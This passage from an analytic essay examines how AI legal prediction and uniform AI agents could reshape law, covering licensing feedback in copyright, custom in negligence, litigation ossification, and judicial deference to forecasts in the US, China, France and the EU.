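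Her payment matters to other film-makers because of how courts decide fair use. The statute lists four factors, and courts treat the effect on the market for the copyrighted work as the most important. This factor is close to circular, since an unlicensed use deprives the owner of a fee only if the owner was entitled to charge one, which is what the court has to decide. Some courts try to avoid the problem by counting only markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". In an established industry, that largely depends on whether people usually pay for such uses.

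Gibson illustrates the result with made-up odds. In the first year, a user has an 80 per cent chance of winning a fair use case but buys a licence to avoid the 20 per cent chance of losing. Others do the same, and by the third year there is an active market in licences. In the fourth year, a user who refuses to pay has only a 20 per cent chance of winning, because a court can now see that people normally pay for this kind of use. The law has changed without a new statute or ruling. Gibson (2020) was still describing his thesis in those terms thirteen years later, writing in *Rights Accretion Redux* that rights would expand even if legislators left the statutes alone and no case made it to court.

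People who copy without paying do little to stop this because they tend to keep quiet to avoid a lawsuit, whereas copyright owners have good reason to publicise the licences they sell. A user who understands the problem also can't solve it alone, because if everyone else keeps paying, refusing to pay only makes her own case harder to win.

A real example is *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996). Publishers had persuaded many copy shops to pay fees for university course packs, then used that market to win a ruling against a shop that refused. A dissenting judge objected that if the publishers had no right to some of these fees, the court should not use the income to justify charging more. The case is good evidence that courts rely on licensing practice, but weaker evidence for Gibson's claim that rights can grow by accident, because these publishers seem to have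 built the market deliberately.

The effect also depends on the area of law. Gibson finds no systematic expansion in patent law, which does not use licensing to define how far a patent reaches. *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care* (Gibson 2008) sets out two general conditions for feedback: the law has to refer to real practice, and practice has to differ consistently from what the law requires. In Gibson's example, a fixed speed limit of 55 stays at 55 even if everyone drives at 70. A limit reset each day to the previous day's average speed would keep rising if people always drove slightly above it. A rule requiring a "safe" speed falls between the two, because a court would consider both how fast people usually drive and the evidence on accidents.

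### Custom and reasonable care

The duty to take reasonable care not to injure others works like the rule about a "safe" speed. The leading case is the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), about tugs that lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings that working radios would have picked up. According to an extract from the opinion on Whitney's economics course page, only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios, although a good set was cheap and fairly reliable. The tug owners had therefore not departed from custom, but Judge Learned Hand still held them liable. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, "but strictly it is never its measure", because a whole trade may have been too slow to adopt a useful device. Custom is evidence of reasonable care, but it does not decide the question.

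Medicine was long an exception. Gibson (2008) found that courts almost always let doctors' customary practice define reasonable care, which makes feedback more likely. In his example, a doctor is nearly certain that a patient's swollen lymph node is only infected but orders an ultrasound to protect herself from a lawsuit. If enough doctors do this, the ultrasound becomes part of reasonable care, and a nervous doctor has to add a biopsy to feel equally safe. Peters (2024) reports that many states have since abandoned the custom-based standard and that others ignore it in practice. A proposed restatement of the law by the American Law Institute, an influential body of lawyers and judges, would also treat custom as relevant but not binding.

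Custom may still influence verdicts more than the formal rule suggests. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a study in which human jurors, deciding whether leaving out a precaution was negligent, gave much more weight to how common the precaution was than to its cost or effectiveness. Language models did the same. An agent that judges reasonableness this way would tend to copy what other agents already do.

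### What uniform agents could do to these rules

Gibson notes that feedback may never begin in a mixed community, because some people are too cautious and others take too many risks. Agents that share a model and a threshold would remove that obstacle. They could also speed up the process. The market in Gibson's copyright example takes about two years to form, but agents could all start buying licences in the week a developer releases an update. Some scholars defend fair use mainly for cases where a licence is too much trouble to arrange. Agents that can arrange one in seconds would weaken that argument.

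The direction of the change would depend on the level of legal risk at which agents refuse to act. In Gibson's example, the use initially has a 20 per cent chance of being unlawful. Agents that refuse anything above 10 per cent would all buy licences, creating the market that later counts against fair use. With a threshold of 50 per cent, they could all copy without paying, unless their owners wanted a licence for fear of heavy damages. If they did copy, no market would form, and copyright owners who objected would have to sue, giving a court the chance to decide. A developer's choice between 10 and 50 per cent could therefore affect how far copyright extends, even if no judge or legislator ever considers that choice.

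Reasonable care could develop in a similar way. Suppose agents that manage flats arrange two boiler inspections a year because their model predicts a 30 per cent chance that a court would consider one inspection negligent. Two inspections become normal, and a tenant injured in a building that had only one can point to what everyone else does. Under *The T. J. Hooper*, the landlord may reply that the second inspection is a waste of money. But only a landlord who skipped it would need that argument, so if every agent arranges two inspections, no court will hear it. If every agent arranged too few, injured tenants would sue, and a court could find the whole trade negligent, as the court did with the tug owners in that case, so the rule corrects too little care more easily than too much.

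If the statute allowed only "customary" fees, the agents' refusal to charge the rental fee would be evidence that it was not customary. An initially mistaken forecast of 70 per cent could then become accurate because the agents had obeyed it.

Courts could limit these effects by giving less weight to what agents do. Gibson cites Richard Epstein's argument that courts should respect custom because it grows out of repeated voluntary dealings between people who have reason to consider each other's interests. Ten thousand agents obeying one forecast are not evidence of such dealings, because their behaviour is closer to one opinion repeated 10,000 times. For copyright, Gibson suggests that courts should continue to consider licences but examine more closely what they prove, as courts in patent cases already do. A judge could ask whether the agents bought licences because the material was worth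 the price or only because their model predicted legal trouble. Answering that would require a record of each agent's reasons. Participants in the workshop on law-following AI discussed how to keep such records, but O'Keefe and colleagues report that the purpose was to help people assign liability and challenge an agent's decisions.

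## Whether reliance on prediction stops the law from developing

Somebody must bring a case before a judge can ask why agents bought licences. If people don't bring claims that software predicts will fail, courts may get fewer chances to reconsider any rule, including the many rules that don't depend on common practice. The law professor Charlotte Alexander warns that the law could become "endogenous and ossified" as a result.

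### Stability, ossification and endogeneity

Law needs some stability because people sign leases and start businesses expecting the rules to hold for a while. Stiglitz points out that legal theorists as different as H. L. A. Hart, Lon Fuller and Joseph Raz agree that law has to be knowable to guide conduct. A rule may last a century because courts have reconsidered it many times and found it sound.

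A legal system ossifies when it can no longer revise its rules as conditions change, so the rules last whether or not they are good. An ossified rule can look the same as a stable one for decades, until somebody has a good reason to object and the system does not consider the objection. Alexander takes the term from Cynthia Estlund, who wrote of law "essentially sealed off" from democratic revision and local experiment.

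Legal endogeneity, a concept introduced by Lauren Edelman, means that the content of law is shaped by the practices it is supposed to regulate. Endogenous law can still change quickly. In Gibson's account of copyright, owners' rights keep expanding because cautious users buy licences they may not need. A statute may ossify without being endogenous if no legislature updates it. Alexander fears that prediction will make law both endogenous and ossified. Past rulings train a model, the model influences which claims lawyers bring, and those claims lead to the rulings that train the next model.

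The AI researcher Mike Cook described a similar loop to VentureBeat. He said that if prediction software became standard, developers in 20 years would be training it on "case outcomes decided by AI". This slightly overstates the point because forecasts don't decide cases, though they can affect which outcomes exist to train on.

### The argument and its main example

Alexander's argument has four premises:

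1. Models learn from past rulings.
2. They therefore give novel claims a low chance of success.
3. Lawyers turn away claims with low scores.
4. Courts change the law only through the cases they get.

If all four are true, greater reliance on prediction makes the law change more slowly.

Her main example is *Elisa B. v. Superior Court*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 2005. Emily B. had given birth to twins, conceived by artificial insemination, while she and Elisa B. were a couple. After they separated, Emily sought child support from Elisa. The governing statute referred to a "mother" and a "father", and no California court had decided a case like it. The judges drew analogies to earlier disputes involving men and women who were not biological parents, a child with three possible parents, and a woman who had raised her half-brother as her son. From these they built a new rule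 that required Elisa to pay child support.

Alexander imagines Emily visiting a lawyer who wants to know how similar claims have fared. There were none, and Alexander doubts that prediction software would have made all the analogies that the court made. It would probably have given Emily's claim a very low score, and the lawyer might have sent her away. If enough lawyers did the same, Alexander argues, courts would see mostly the kinds of claim that had already won. She calls this "a sort of super stare decisis" (stare decisis is the practice of following precedent).

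Engstrom and Gelbach (2020), in *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism*, similarly warn of prediction "draining the law of its capacity to adapt to new developments". They add that the legal system may lose legitimacy if disputes end in "server farms" instead of public argument, even when every forecast is accurate. They offer this as a possibility that other scholars' work suggests. Most of their article is about court procedure over the next ten or fifteen years.

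### What a model can learn about a new claim

Models and lawyers both learn from the past, so the question is whether models are more backward-looking than the people whose judgment they replace. Stiglitz's model used the briefs in each new case as well as the record of old ones. General-purpose language models also train on scholarship, news and dissenting opinions, which may contain signs of a coming change before any court acts on them.

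Whether novelty lowers a claim's score depends on what is new about it. Emily's claim had no close precedent on either side. With little relevant data, a calibrated model should give an uncertain forecast for such a claim, not predict that it will lose. Alexander's doubt rests partly on machine learning's weakness at analogy. As an example of what programs could do, she gave the well-known trick of completing "king minus man plus woman" with "queen". Language models have since earned top grades in law school exams, which weakens this part of her argument. She also argues that judges' ideology and public opinion influence how many analogies a court will accept, and that both are hard to model. Better reasoning by language models does not remove that difficulty. Researchers can't settle the matter by giving Emily's facts to a current model, because the ruling is probably in its training data.

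Claims that contradict a precedent are more likely to be given a low chance of success. Stiglitz's example is *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the US Supreme Court held that racially segregated public schools were unconstitutional. The claim contradicted *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), which had allowed "separate but equal" facilities. In the years before *Brown*, the justices had become stricter about whether separate facilities were really equal but had refused to reconsider the principle. Even Thurgood Marshall, who led the challenge, doubted that a majority was ready to overrule *Plessy*. Stiglitz thinks a model would probably have predicted defeat, because it would have missed how much society and the justices had changed. A model that took account of the trend in recent rulings might have done better, but this too is guesswork.

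The argument applies even when the forecasts are accurate. Suppose lawyers consider 20 challenges to an outdated rule, each with a 5 per cent chance of success. A perfectly calibrated model gives each challenge 5 per cent, and every lawyer who relies on it declines to bring the case. Each decision is sensible for the client, but together they mean that no court hears a challenge to the rule. If all 20 challenges had gone ahead, and their chances were independent, the probability of at least one success would have been 64 per cent. A single success would have helped everyone affected by the rule.

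### Why lawyers turn claims away

Lawyers were refusing claims based on forecasts long before they had software to make those forecasts. In 2014 and 2015, Alexander, Camille Gear Rich and Zev Eigen studied lawyers who represent employees. These lawyers had come to think discrimination claims were hard to win, and had moved towards claims for unpaid wages, which are easier to prove. Some people with good discrimination claims could not find a lawyer.

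This is the best evidence that pessimistic forecasts keep claims out of court. It also weakens the case against AI in particular, because software may change little if lawyers already screen clients this way. Alexander worries that software would "cement these same patterns in place". It could also make the screening more uniform, so a client whom one lawyer refuses would gain less by trying another.

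Lawyers refuse these cases because of how they earn their fees. Suppose a lawyer keeps a third of any money recovered and spends $15,000 of time on each case. A $100,000 claim with a 60 per cent chance of success brings an average fee of $20,000, for an average profit of $5,000. At a 20 per cent chance, the average fee is about $6,700, and the lawyer loses about $8,300 on average.

One reply is that better forecasts let a firm balance its risks. Alexander suggests that lawyers could take on many near-certain winners to hedge the risk of cases like *Elisa B.* This works for long shots with a large payoff. A $600,000 claim with a 20 per cent chance brings an average fee of $40,000, but four times out of five the lawyer gets nothing, so a small firm needs steady income to survive the losses. The hedge helps much less with a $100,000 claim that has the same chance, because it lets the firm afford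 to lose $8,300 on the case but gives it no financial reason to do so.

Forecasts can also draw attention to claims that lawyers have overlooked. Gregg Shavitz, a personal injury lawyer in South Florida, discovered by accident that some of his clients were owed wages. He began to specialize in overtime claims, and his firm grew into one of the busiest in the country for them. Alexander found that injury lawyers moving into this field helped cause a boom in wage lawsuits in the early 2000s. Software that searched case records for winnable but neglected claims might produce more discoveries like his. It would find claims that courts already accept more easily than claims, like Emily's, that no court has considered.

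Some lawyers, whom Alexander calls "cause lawyers", care more about the ruling than the fee. They take cases to establish a new reading of the law or right a historic wrong, and they come from across the political spectrum. Government lawyers also press arguments that courts have rejected before. A low predicted chance of winning still matters to such litigants. For the union in the earlier overtime example, a fall in that chance from 60 to 10 per cent would raise the value the precedent must have to justify the case from $50,000 to $300,000. A national organisation may still think the case worth bringing, as Marshall and his colleagues did when they went ahead despite their own doubts.

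*Brown* therefore suggests that bad odds don't stop a determined litigant. Stiglitz accepts this, and limits his concern to "the slowing of learning" in the legal system. People can also sue without a lawyer, and many more now do. But most of them lose, and a case that ends early on a procedural point rarely tests a legal rule.

### How new cases renew old law

Legislatures and regulators can change the law without waiting for a lawsuit, so the premise that change depends on cases applies only to judge-made law. Economists and lawyers have several theories of how judge-made law improves. According to Stiglitz, these theories involve different mechanisms, but all require a flow of cases.

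Paul Rubin and George Priest argued separately in 1977 that inefficient rules, which cost people more than an alternative would, produce a disproportionate share of litigation. Under the settlement condition, if the two sides' estimates differ by 0.2 and a trial would cost them $30,000 together, they go to trial when more than $150,000 is at stake. An inefficient rule that raises the stakes from $100,000 to $200,000 therefore brings the dispute to court. If a shared forecast then halves the difference to 0.1, the threshold rises to $300,000 and the dispute settles again.

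This theory is attractive because it does not require judges to recognise bad rules. In the invented example below, a court tosses a coin to choose between a good rule and a bad one whenever a case tests the current rule.

| Situation | Yearly chance that a case tests the bad rule | Yearly chance that a case tests the good rule | Average wait to replace the bad rule | Time spent under the good rule in the long run |
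|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 10% | 2% | 20 years | 83% |
| Forecasts halve all challenges | 5% | 1% | 40 years | 83% |
| Forecasts deter only challenges to the bad rule | 2% | 2% | 100 years | 50% |

Halving all litigation slows improvement without changing how often the good rule applies in the long run. The result in the bottom row is much worse, because the court no longer gets more chances to correct the bad rule than to abandon the good one. This could happen if the bad rule has many precedents behind it and every model predicts that challengers will probably lose. Real judges decide better than a coin flip would, so the numbers illustrate only how much the mix of cases matters.

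In 1976, William Landes and Richard Posner described precedent as an asset that loses value over time and needs continual renewal. In an invented example, an area of law has 1,000 useful rulings, and 5 per cent become obsolete each year. Courts must add 50 a year to keep the number steady. If they add only 25, the number falls towards 500, reaching 750 after about 14 years. Prediction could cause problems here even if no one wanted to overturn a precedent, because old rulings would gradually stop matching new disputes. Holmes's belief that courts restate nearly all of the law in each generation depends on this renewal continuing.

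Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer model a less dramatic kind of growth, in which judges distinguish new facts from old ones. The Ninth Circuit did this when it treated Perplexity's assistant differently from the company in *Power Ventures*. Stiglitz thinks most legal learning probably comes from such small distinctions, although he does not measure it. If he is right, ossification is more likely to occur in routine disputes than in landmark cases like *Brown*, which had a national movement behind it. The parties to a dispute about whether an old exception covers a slightly different kind of lease want to save money, and if they settle, no one will notice that a court could have made the law more precise.

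The loss would be smaller if forecasts kept only routine disputes out of court. Courts learn little from another claim on familiar facts, and settling it gives judges more time for hard cases. But a case that could change the law often looks easy to decide beforehand, because existing precedents make it likely to lose. Forecasting software has no obvious way to distinguish a hopeless claim from one that deserves to succeed even though no such claim has succeeded before.

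The decline of trials is also an imperfect measure of this loss, because an area of law can have very few trials and still develop through appeals on early rulings. The Ninth Circuit's Perplexity ruling, for example, came from an appeal against a preliminary injunction, before any trial. Leandra Lederman's statement that "a trial is a prerequisite to precedent", which Stiglitz quotes, is therefore too strong. But the law does need parties who litigate long enough to get an appellate opinion.

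### Consumer contracts as a comparison

No study has measured whether AI prediction stops the law from developing. Alexander knew of no research on how prediction software affects lawyers' choice of clients, and she calls its effect on unusual claims an open empirical question. The nearest evidence comes from areas of law where courts came to hear fewer cases for reasons other than AI prediction.

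*The Hollowed Out Common Law* (Issacharoff and Marotta-Wurgler, 2020) studied disputes about consumer contracts that people accept electronically or whose terms arrive only after purchase. Cases about electronic consumer contracts have declined in state courts, where one would expect the rules to develop because contract law in the United States is mostly state law. The great majority are now class actions in federal court, in which one lawsuit covers many customers. The paper explains that few people would sue alone over the small sums involved, and it attributes the move to federal court partly to the Class Action Fairness Act, a statute that brought more class actions under federal control.

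Federal judges have therefore been developing state contract law with little guidance from state courts. Issacharoff and Marotta-Wurgler describe a "tournament effect", in which one or a few influential rulings, usually from a federal appeals court, set the standard that other courts follow, including the states' highest courts. The law has continued to develop, but from fewer sources. The study therefore does not support Myriam Gilles's earlier prediction that arbitration would end the development of doctrine altogether in whole categories of cases.

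Issacharoff and Marotta-Wurgler conjecture that contract terms forcing customers into private arbitration, and forbidding them to combine their claims, reduced the number of public rulings. Arbitration clauses keep strong, weak and novel claims alike out of court, whereas forecasts mainly affect claims whose outcome looks predictable, and a litigant can ignore a forecast. The study is useful mainly for showing what can happen when cases become scarce. If a few rulings set the standard for the whole country, a mistake in one of them spreads further, and courts have fewer occasions to notice it. A prediction model would also learn the winning rule, and would forecast a low chance of success for anyone who proposed a different one.

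A direct study of prediction would need records of the claims lawyers refused and the forecasts they had seen. Researchers could compare fields that adopted the software early with similar fields that adopted it late, and count rulings on questions no court had answered before. But Alexander expects legal software to advance fastest where data are plentiful, disputes are repetitive and rules are already stable, so slow legal change in those fields might have nothing to do with the software. Arbitration and the recent rise in lawsuits by people without lawyers would further complicate the comparison.

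### Whether worse forecasts bring cases back

Ossification may have a natural limit. In the equilibrium Stiglitz imagines, too few rulings make forecasts worse, and the resulting mistakes bring disputes back to court, unless both sides believe the same bad forecast.

Engstrom and Gelbach give another reason to expect forecasts to deteriorate, based on the "Lucas critique". The economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past behaviour may disappear once people act on them. If software shows that one court is unusually fast, litigants will file there until the extra cases slow it down. In Engstrom and Gelbach's second example, one court dismisses 60 per cent of injury claims at an early stage and another dismisses 20 per cent. Once defendants know this, they will try to move their cases to the harsher court. Its dismissal rate will fall if the claims that arrive are stronger than the ones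 it used to hear.

In both examples, people act on the forecast by going to court, so court records soon reveal the error. When a model underrates a novel claim, the lawyer refuses the client, and no outcome exists to correct the forecast. As with the rental fee, errors that discourage people from acting tend to last longer than errors that encourage them. Model decay might therefore keep cases coming to court without bringing in the claims most useful for revising the law.

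### Proposed remedies

Alexander wants developers to improve how software reasons by analogy. She also suggests overtraining models on novel claims that succeeded, so that unusual cases can get a favourable forecast. She adapts this idea from OpenAI, which tried to reduce racist output from its language model GPT-3 by giving it extra texts with the opposite tendency.

Overtraining a model on *Elisa B.*, by showing it that case many times and the novel claims that failed only once, would make it overestimate how often novel claims succeed. If it reports a 25 per cent chance for claims that win 5 per cent of the time, clients will spend money on claims they will probably lose, and lawyers who lose repeatedly will stop trusting it. A developer could instead keep the probability accurate and add a separate note that few past cases resemble this one, or that a win would settle an open question.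 That would help a cause lawyer find test cases without misleading a client who only wants to be paid.

Alexander proposes that law firms never make a decision on the software's output alone. In her example, a tenant is fighting eviction, and an old criminal conviction lowers her predicted chance of winning. The forecast may be accurate, but a creative lawyer who meets the tenant might see a defence that the forecast does not reflect. This safeguard is easy to adopt and would catch some errors. However, it would not change what a weak claim is worth to the firm, and a busy lawyer could comply by glancing at the file and agreeing with the score. The employment lawyers in Alexander's own study used only human judgment, and they still turned away people with good claims.

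Stiglitz suggests that courts could make their rulings harder to predict, since they control much of the data. Models learn about individual judges from the opinions they sign, so a court that issued more unsigned opinions would be harder to predict. But this would also make it harder for people to follow the law. A less certain forecast wouldn't necessarily help a novel claim either, because a lawyer may refuse a case whose odds they can't estimate.

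Alexander's most promising remedy is for government agencies to study how private lawyers use prediction software and bring the kinds of cases those lawyers neglect. An agency doesn't need a share of the winnings to pay its staff, so it can afford to lose nineteen cases to win the twentieth. The agency would need firms to report the claims they refuse, because those claims don't appear in court records. It would also need the political will to sue, and Alexander acknowledges that government lawyers follow the administration's position. The cuts in federal civil rights and consumer enforcement in 2025 show how quickly that will can weaken. Agencies are least likely to help when the novel claim is against the government, as it was in *Brown*, so those cases would still depend on private organisations willing to fund lawsuits they will probably lose.

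## What changes when judges see the forecast

An organisation can fund a case despite a poor forecast, but the judge may have seen the forecast too. On 17 March 2026, US Chief Justice John Roberts discussed AI in a public conversation at Rice University in Texas. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Other Comments From Chief Justice Roberts* (2026) reports that he suggested judges will need a "great deal of courage" to disagree with AI. He called courage an "overlooked virtue of a judge". Stiglitz thinks Roberts meant disagreeing with a confident prediction of who will win. Roberts did not sound alarmed about AI in general. Rice University's *Inside the court* quotes him telling people considering law school that AI will make mistakes, "but so do young lawyers".

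Forecasts can change which disputes a judge hears. If judges defer to forecasts, a forecast can also change how a dispute ends, even when the evidence and arguments are the same. Thurgood Marshall brought *Brown* despite his own doubts, but he could not have stopped the justices from reading a forecast that he would lose.

Judges can learn what prediction software forecasts without using it themselves. The forecasts in *Chatrie* appeared in the National Law Review on 17 June 2026, while the case was before the Supreme Court. Anyone at the court could have read them, though there is no sign that they influenced any of the justices.

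A trial judge has a good reason to consult a forecast of how the appeals court would rule, because the judge is trying to follow that court. Roberts worries about a forecast of the judge's own decision, which is not a legal reason to decide that way.

### A model of partial deference

Take the overtime claims again. Let m be the share that workers would win if judges never saw a forecast, p the published forecast, and w the weight that judges give it, from 0 (they ignore it) to 1 (they always follow it). The share that workers actually win is

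y = (1 − w)m + wp

Suppose workers would win 60 per cent of these claims if judges saw no forecast, but the software wrongly predicts that they will win 20 per cent. If judges give the forecast and their own view equal weight, workers will win 40 per cent.

A forecast comes true if p = y. Substituting p for y gives (1 − w)p = (1 − w)m, so when w is below 1, the only forecast that comes true is m. (At w = 1 every forecast comes true, which is the circularity problem.) Partial deference therefore can't keep a wrong forecast in place forever, unlike the litigation funders in the earlier example. But an error can still last a long time when w is close to 1, because each retraining multiplies it by w.

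| Weight judges give the forecast (w) | Share workers win when the forecast is 20% | Gap between forecast and results | Retrainings needed to at least halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40 points | 1 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 20 points | 1 |
| 0.9 | 24% | 4 points | 7 |
| 0.99 | 20.4% | 0.4 points | 69 |

The third column shows why people may not notice the mistake. At w = 0.9, the forecast is 40 points from the share of wins judges would grant on their own, but only four points from the share they actually grant. Chance alone typically moves the share of wins in a sample of 100 rulings by about four points, so the company would have little reason to doubt its software.

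The table also applies only if the company retrains on just the latest round of rulings. If it pools every round since it first published a forecast and weights them equally, halving the error at w = 0.9 takes more than 500 rounds. A company that knew w could correct the forecast immediately by solving 24 = 0.1m + 0.9 × 20 to get 60. To find w, it would need some rulings by judges who had not seen the forecast.

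So far m has stayed fixed, but judges' views change as society does. Suppose m rises by one percentage point each round. With w = 0.9, the forecast eventually trails m by ten points and the rulings trail it by nine. Judges' decisions then change as fast as their own views do, but about nine rounds late. If judges ignored the forecast, it would trail m by one point and the rulings would match m.

Precedent causes a more serious problem, because judges form their views partly from earlier rulings. Suppose that after each round, m moves a tenth of the way towards the share of claims that workers have just won. If m starts at 60 per cent, the forecast starts at 20 per cent and w is 0.9, the forecast and the judges' own views converge at about 41 per cent. The forecast is then accurate, but only because the judges' views have moved away from the original 60 per cent. Partial deference fully corrects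 the forecast's errors only if the mistaken rulings do not change what later judges think the law is.

The model uses the same weight, w, for every case, whereas a real judge would probably defer more when the law is unclear. It also does not separate deference from persuasion. A judge who is surprised by a forecast might reread the briefs, find a precedent she had missed and change her mind because of it. That would raise w just as if she had deferred because she doubted her own judgment.

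### What judges do with risk scores

To measure w, researchers could give judges the same mock case with different forecasts. If judges who saw a 30 per cent forecast ruled for the worker 52 per cent of the time, and those who saw 70 per cent did so 60 per cent of the time, w would be the eight-point difference in rulings divided by the 40-point difference in forecasts, or 0.2. No well-known study has done this with forecasts of rulings. The closest research concerns risk scores, which many American judges see when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial.

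The best-designed study is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (2023). It tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's age and criminal history to estimate the risk of missing court or being arrested again. The judge received the scores and a recommendation in randomly chosen cases and decided without them in the rest. Across 1,891 first arrests, seeing them had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. There were weak signs that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.

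Judges can give the scores substantial weight even when the average effect is small. In the deference model, a forecast moves the result by w(p − m). Suppose w is 0.5, and half the forecasts are ten points above what the judge would otherwise have done and half are ten points below. The forecasts then move half the decisions up by five points and half down by five, so the average change is zero. The Dane County trial randomised whether the judge saw a report but did not alter the scores, so its overall result is compatible with a fairly high w.

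A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. Using several years of statewide data, Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges changed how they set bail but gradually returned to their old habits, and that the number of defendants released rose only slightly. The same law reformed other parts of the criminal justice system, which makes the effect of the scores harder to isolate. Still, the return to old habits suggests that w can fall as judges get used to a tool.

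Judges responded more clearly in Virginia, where they see risk scores at sentencing. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, reports that defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores received shorter ones. But judges tended to depart from the recommendations for young defendants, whose age raised their scores, and sentence them more leniently.

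These results are only a rough guide to how judges would respond to forecasts of rulings. Judges have no special ability to predict whether a defendant will offend again, so deferring to a risk score may be sensible, but deciding legal questions is their job. Appeal judges also have weeks to think and must usually publish their reasons, whereas a bail hearing may last minutes. These differences suggest that judges would give a forecast of a ruling less weight than a risk score.

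Other differences suggest the opposite. A judge who releases a defendant against the software's advice may be blamed if the defendant commits a crime, while a judge who rules against a forecast can be criticized for getting the law wrong. She may be embarrassed if the forecast comes from a system with a good record and the losing side quotes it in an appeal. Roberts's remark is about this kind of pressure, which the studies of bail and sentencing did not test.

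### Judges and language models

The University of Chicago's *How do AI 'judges' compare to human ones?*, a report on an April 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner, cites surveys in which most federal judges said they used AI in some capacity. One appeals judge asked a language model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He found the answer helpful and disclosed the experiment in his opinion, although the point did not decide the case. He asked the model to interpret a word rather than forecast a ruling, but a judge could defer to either kind of answer.

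Posner also described an experiment on choice of law, the rules for deciding which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes, while AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. A judge who reads about these results might reasonably give more weight to a model's answers on technical questions. But the judges and the models worked separately, so the experiment does not show how a judge would respond to a model's advice.

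Village Magazine describes a study presented in 2025 in which twelve British judges, five of them from the UK Supreme Court, gave interviews about AI. Almost all were sceptical. But these senior judges are a small and unusual group, and people who expect to resist a machine's advice may still follow it when they are tired or have many cases to finish.

### Similar-case searches and deviation alerts in China

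Chinese courts have gone further than most in giving judges software that compares their work with past cases. In 2020 the Supreme People's Court, the country's highest court, told judges to search for similar cases before deciding certain disputes, including those where the rules are unclear. If a party relies on one of the court's "guiding cases", the judge has to state in the judgment whether it follows that case and why. In its 2022 opinions on AI, the court supported automatic retrieval of similar cases and warnings when a ruling deviates from them. It also barred AI from deciding cases in a judge's place and said its output may be used only for reference.

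A retrieved case and a deviation alert put different kinds of pressure on a judge. With retrieval, she can read the earlier judgments and explain why the facts of her case are different. An alert marks her decision as unusual, which may be because she has made a mistake or because the case is new. Neither is strictly a forecast, but if an alert is based on the average of past rulings, that average works like the prediction p in the deference model. If the judge's superiors can see the alert too, ignoring it may be riskier for her, and w would probably rise.

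*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026) compares AI in the courts of Brazil, China and the United States, with particular attention to governance and local conditions. Those conditions could affect how judges respond to a forecast more than the software does. Judges who are secure in their jobs might take an alert as a useful reminder, while judges who are not might feel they have to follow it.

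Alerts can also make courts treat similar people more alike. Suppose one judge would rule for workers in 30 per cent of overtime claims and another in 70 per cent, although they get the same mix of cases. Both see a forecast of 50 per cent. If w is 0.5, their rates become 40 and 60 per cent, and a worker's chances depend half as much on which judge she gets. The disadvantage is that a judge who was right when the others were wrong also moves towards the average.

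### France's ban and the EU's oversight rules

Article 33 of France's justice reform law of 23 March 2019 forbids anyone to reuse the identity data of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. Offenders face up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, upheld the ban, accepting that profiling could expose judges to pressure and encourage litigants to choose courts based on their judges.

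Under the ban, a company can still use the facts of past cases to forecast how French courts will rule, provided it does not profile individual judges. American research suggests that the ban removes useful information. In *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, Mahari and Lera (2024) studied 112,312 civil lawsuits in US trial courts and found that judges' biographies and early-career citations both helped to predict their decisions. The courts had assigned cases to judges at random, so the differences between judges' rulings did not simply reflect different kinds of case.

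French judges can still read forecasts, so the ban does not directly reduce deference, but it may change the effect of deference. Forecasts built from each judge's own record would give the two judges in the overtime example 30 and 70 per cent, and following them would leave the judges as far apart as before. An anonymous forecast would give both judges 50 per cent, and following it would bring them closer together. France adopted the ban to protect judges from outside pressure, but a judge who sees only anonymous forecasts may feel more pressure to agree with her colleagues.

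The EU's AI Act deals with judges' use of AI more directly. Annex III classes a system as high-risk if it is meant to help a judicial authority research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. Software for purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments, falls outside that category. Once the high-risk rules apply, providers will have to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard the output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine. The Act's preamble states that a human must still make the final decision.

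A forecasting tool built for judges would very probably count as high-risk under this test. The category excludes a forecast sold only to litigants, even if one of them later shows it to a judge, and a forecast that a judge reads in a newspaper. The Act requires that judges can override the software, but judges everywhere already have that power. Roberts worried that they might be afraid to use it. A warning about automation bias could help, but evidence from Virginia suggests that judges resist software mainly when they have a definite reason to disagree with it.

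### Making judges harder to predict

Stiglitz wants courts to use their control over the data to raise or lower their predictability. He thinks the best level is somewhere between none and total. He prefers measures that stay within existing judicial practice and describes three, which differ in how deeply they affect a court's work.

The mildest option is to change when a federal appeals court names the judges who will hear a case. The D.C. Circuit already names them about two months before the argument, the Eighth Circuit about one month, and many others one or two weeks, while the Fourth, Seventh and Federal Circuits wait until the morning of the argument. Court staff could change the date without asking any judge to work differently, and the public would still learn the names eventually. But this works only where a few judges from a larger court hear each case. In the US Supreme Court,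 all nine justices normally decide each case, so everyone knows in advance who they will be.

Unsigned opinions would work there too, because they give the least information to anyone trying to predict an individual judge. Separate opinions give the most, and judges in Britain's House of Lords traditionally wrote them, as the early US Supreme Court justices did. Stiglitz warns against confusing unsigned opinions with poorly explained ones. Many of the Supreme Court's recent emergency rulings have been both, but a court can publish full reasons without saying who wrote them. He also accepts that removing names may change the decisions, since some courts adopted the practice so that judges would act as an institution.

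Unsigned opinions reduce transparency more than late disclosure of a panel does. Readers cannot compare an unsigned opinion with what its author wrote in earlier cases or criticise a judge for being inconsistent. Lawyers who appear before a court every month would lose less than others, because they also learn how its judges think by watching them. A small firm or a person without a lawyer would have to rely on a less informative public record.

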